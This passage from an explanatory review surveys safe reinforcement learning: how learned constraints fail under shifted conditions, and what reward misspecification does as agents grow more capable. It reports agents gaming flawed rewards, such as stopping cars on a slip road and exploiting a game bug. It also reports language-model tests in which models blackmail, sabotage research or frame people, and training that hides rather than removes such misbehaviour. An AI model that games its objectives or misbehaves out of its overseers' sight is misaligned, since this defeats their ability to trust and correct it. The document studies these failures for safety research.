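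The designers' cost function was just as suitable for the new patients, but the agents had learned to satisfy it for one body and could not observe the traits that made the other bodies different. Every agent in the study trained under a constraint, so the results don't show whether constrained agents transfer to new patients worse than unconstrained ones. Some of the new patients may also be harder to treat. Girstl and colleagues make a similar point about moved hazards, noting that even a perfect agent can't reach the goal safely if hazards block the whole path. Training a separate agent on each new patient would have shown how much of the loss was avoidable.

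A shield recovered some of the loss. Before the agent acted, a second model predicted how each likely action would affect the patient's glucose, and the shield made dangerous actions less likely. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, this raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 14 percentage points, to 93%. Without pumps, the gain was only 4.5 points, and glucose swung more widely than before. The shield also did little for the weakest agents, because it chose among actions they already favoured.

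GS and colleagues tested their PointGoal agents with random noise in the motors and sensors. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent missed its task or overspent:

| Method | No noise | Motor noise | Motor and sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.6% | 10.4% | 47.9% |
| TRPO | 12.3% | 11.8% | 37.9% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.8% | 8.1% | 78.7% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.9% | 3.0% | 68.2% |

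Motor noise made almost no difference. Once the sensors were noisy as well, the constrained agents went from the lowest failure rates to the highest. The combined rate also counts missed tasks, and every agent's average reward fell close to zero, so the constrained agents may not have hit more hazards. GS and colleagues trained only one agent per method, so the ranking might change with another set of runs. Still, TRPO-Lagrangian's result in the first column did not predict its result in the third.

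Other studies changed the physics or added obstacles or agents after training. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, varied gravity, friction, mass and two other properties between 0.3 and 1.7 in training. In testing they used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 2.5, and added obstacles. They gave six existing methods the true values as input, while their own shield had to infer them. Most of the six still failed to keep a consistent balance between return and cost. Constrained policy optimisation and a method that tracks unspent budget kept costs low but gave up return, so their low costs may partly reflect doing less. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained groups of three agents and then put more agents on a map of the same size.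 The paper's own method stayed safe, but the comparison methods became unsafe.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on this kind of loss:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation}) \le \alpha + L\,\delta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the violation rate under the original conditions, $\delta$ is the size of the change, and $L$ measures how sensitive safety is to the change. If $\alpha$ is 1% and $L$ is 0.1, a change of size 0.5 can raise the rate to at most 6%. The bound assumes that the environment and its costs vary smoothly. A designer who has tested only the original conditions knows $\alpha$ but not $L$, which determines whether compliance will last.

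### More capable agents

Greater capability can also make an agent behave worse, even in the same environment. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing network size, and also scored every agent on the true reward. For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, suddenly in four of those cases.

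In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped cars also raised the average journey time. An observer would have had no warning of this from the smaller networks' behaviour.

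Four of the flawed rewards gave too little weight to a penalty or other term that the true reward also contained. According to Pan and colleagues' summary, only one of these, a small penalty on changing lanes, caused the true reward to fall as network size increased. Four of the other five rewards did so, and most of those five left out a concern or measured the wrong quantity. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because even a weak penalty gives the agent some incentive that a missing one would not. Weak penalties can still cause problems. In the Atari game, an agent with too small a penalty for jerky movement did better on the true reward at first and then worse as training went on.

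Another Atari agent was supposed to keep its plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks mostly flew better and fired less, as intended. But some agents complied with the shooting penalty by exploiting a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing.

### Do constraints only move the problem?

Somebody still has to specify the cost, and an agent can comply perfectly with a badly chosen one. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constrained reinforcement learning is therefore "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it".

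They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They conjecture that it helps to keep the "do"s, which go into the reward, separate from the "don't"s, which go into the costs. A reward for assembling widgets may be useless to a robot that assembles doodads, but a cost for hitting people applies to both tasks. Separate costs should therefore be easier to learn and to transfer to new tasks, and agents should meet them more reliably.

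Turner and colleagues raised a different difficulty in the same year. Much safe reinforcement learning aims to prevent irrecoverable mistakes during training, but an agent with the wrong objective can still end up with an arbitrarily bad policy. They also did not assume that designers can list every relevant constraint. If the parcel robot is rewarded for scanning a parcel at the recipient's door, it could stay within 80 units of charge on every shift, never touch anybody, and still leave every parcel out in the rain.

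The reply is strongest on the requirement itself. Ramirez and colleagues note that a limit has a clear meaning in its own units, so it transfers more naturally between tasks than a penalty coefficient, which depends on the scale of each task's objective. A limit of 25 unsafe contacts means the same whether a delivery earns 1 or 100. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies how to infer rewards from expert demonstrations, likewise argues that learned rewards transfer efficiently to new tasks only if the method explicitly accounts for safety.

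A constraint learned from human behaviour transfers less easily. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a program that infers what an expert is avoiding from demonstrations of the expert driving through a forest. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the program learns the full set of states from which a crash is inevitable, not just the locations of the trees. A competent driver avoids both, so the demonstrations can't be used to distinguish them.

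The larger set depends on the vehicle. At 10 metres per second, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so the program would learn that 12 metres from a tree is safe. A heavier car that brakes half as hard needs 20 metres, and the learned constraint would let it drive into the tree. The program did not learn the rule "do not hit trees", which applies to both cars. The same failure could occur in Ray and colleagues' example of a robot that must not hit people, if the next robot had a longer arm or weaker brakes.

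Their conjecture about reliability remains open. Testing it would require comparing two agents with the same information about safety, one with a single combined reward and the other with a separate cost, in conditions neither had trained on. The diabetes results show that a separate cost does not by itself make compliance carry over to new patients, even when the cost still describes the right goal.

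Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, since a designer may find it much easier to specify "do not hit people" than to specify everything a good courier does. This helps with harms that somebody has thought of, but separating the cost from the reward doesn't answer Turner and colleagues' point, which is about the harms nobody has thought of.

### Two ways to pass the same test

In language models, researchers can compare improving a test score with improving behaviour unusually directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested for misbehaviour using fictional dilemmas in which one of Anthropic's models could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when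 the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

Separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour, did not show a matching improvement. The researchers consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

They then tried examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. These were much less like the test, where the model itself has to act, but they cut misbehaviour on the test by about the same amount with about a twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on them also did better on the audit. Two models could therefore score almost the same on the dilemmas and behave differently elsewhere.

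Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate good answers rather than subtracting a cost from its reward, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same pattern. It was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

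In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how a model should behave, using different specifications for different models. They then fine-tuned the models on the same examples of good behaviour. Two models could still generalise to different values, much as the parcel robot's training fitted both "avoid wet floors" and "avoid yellow signs".
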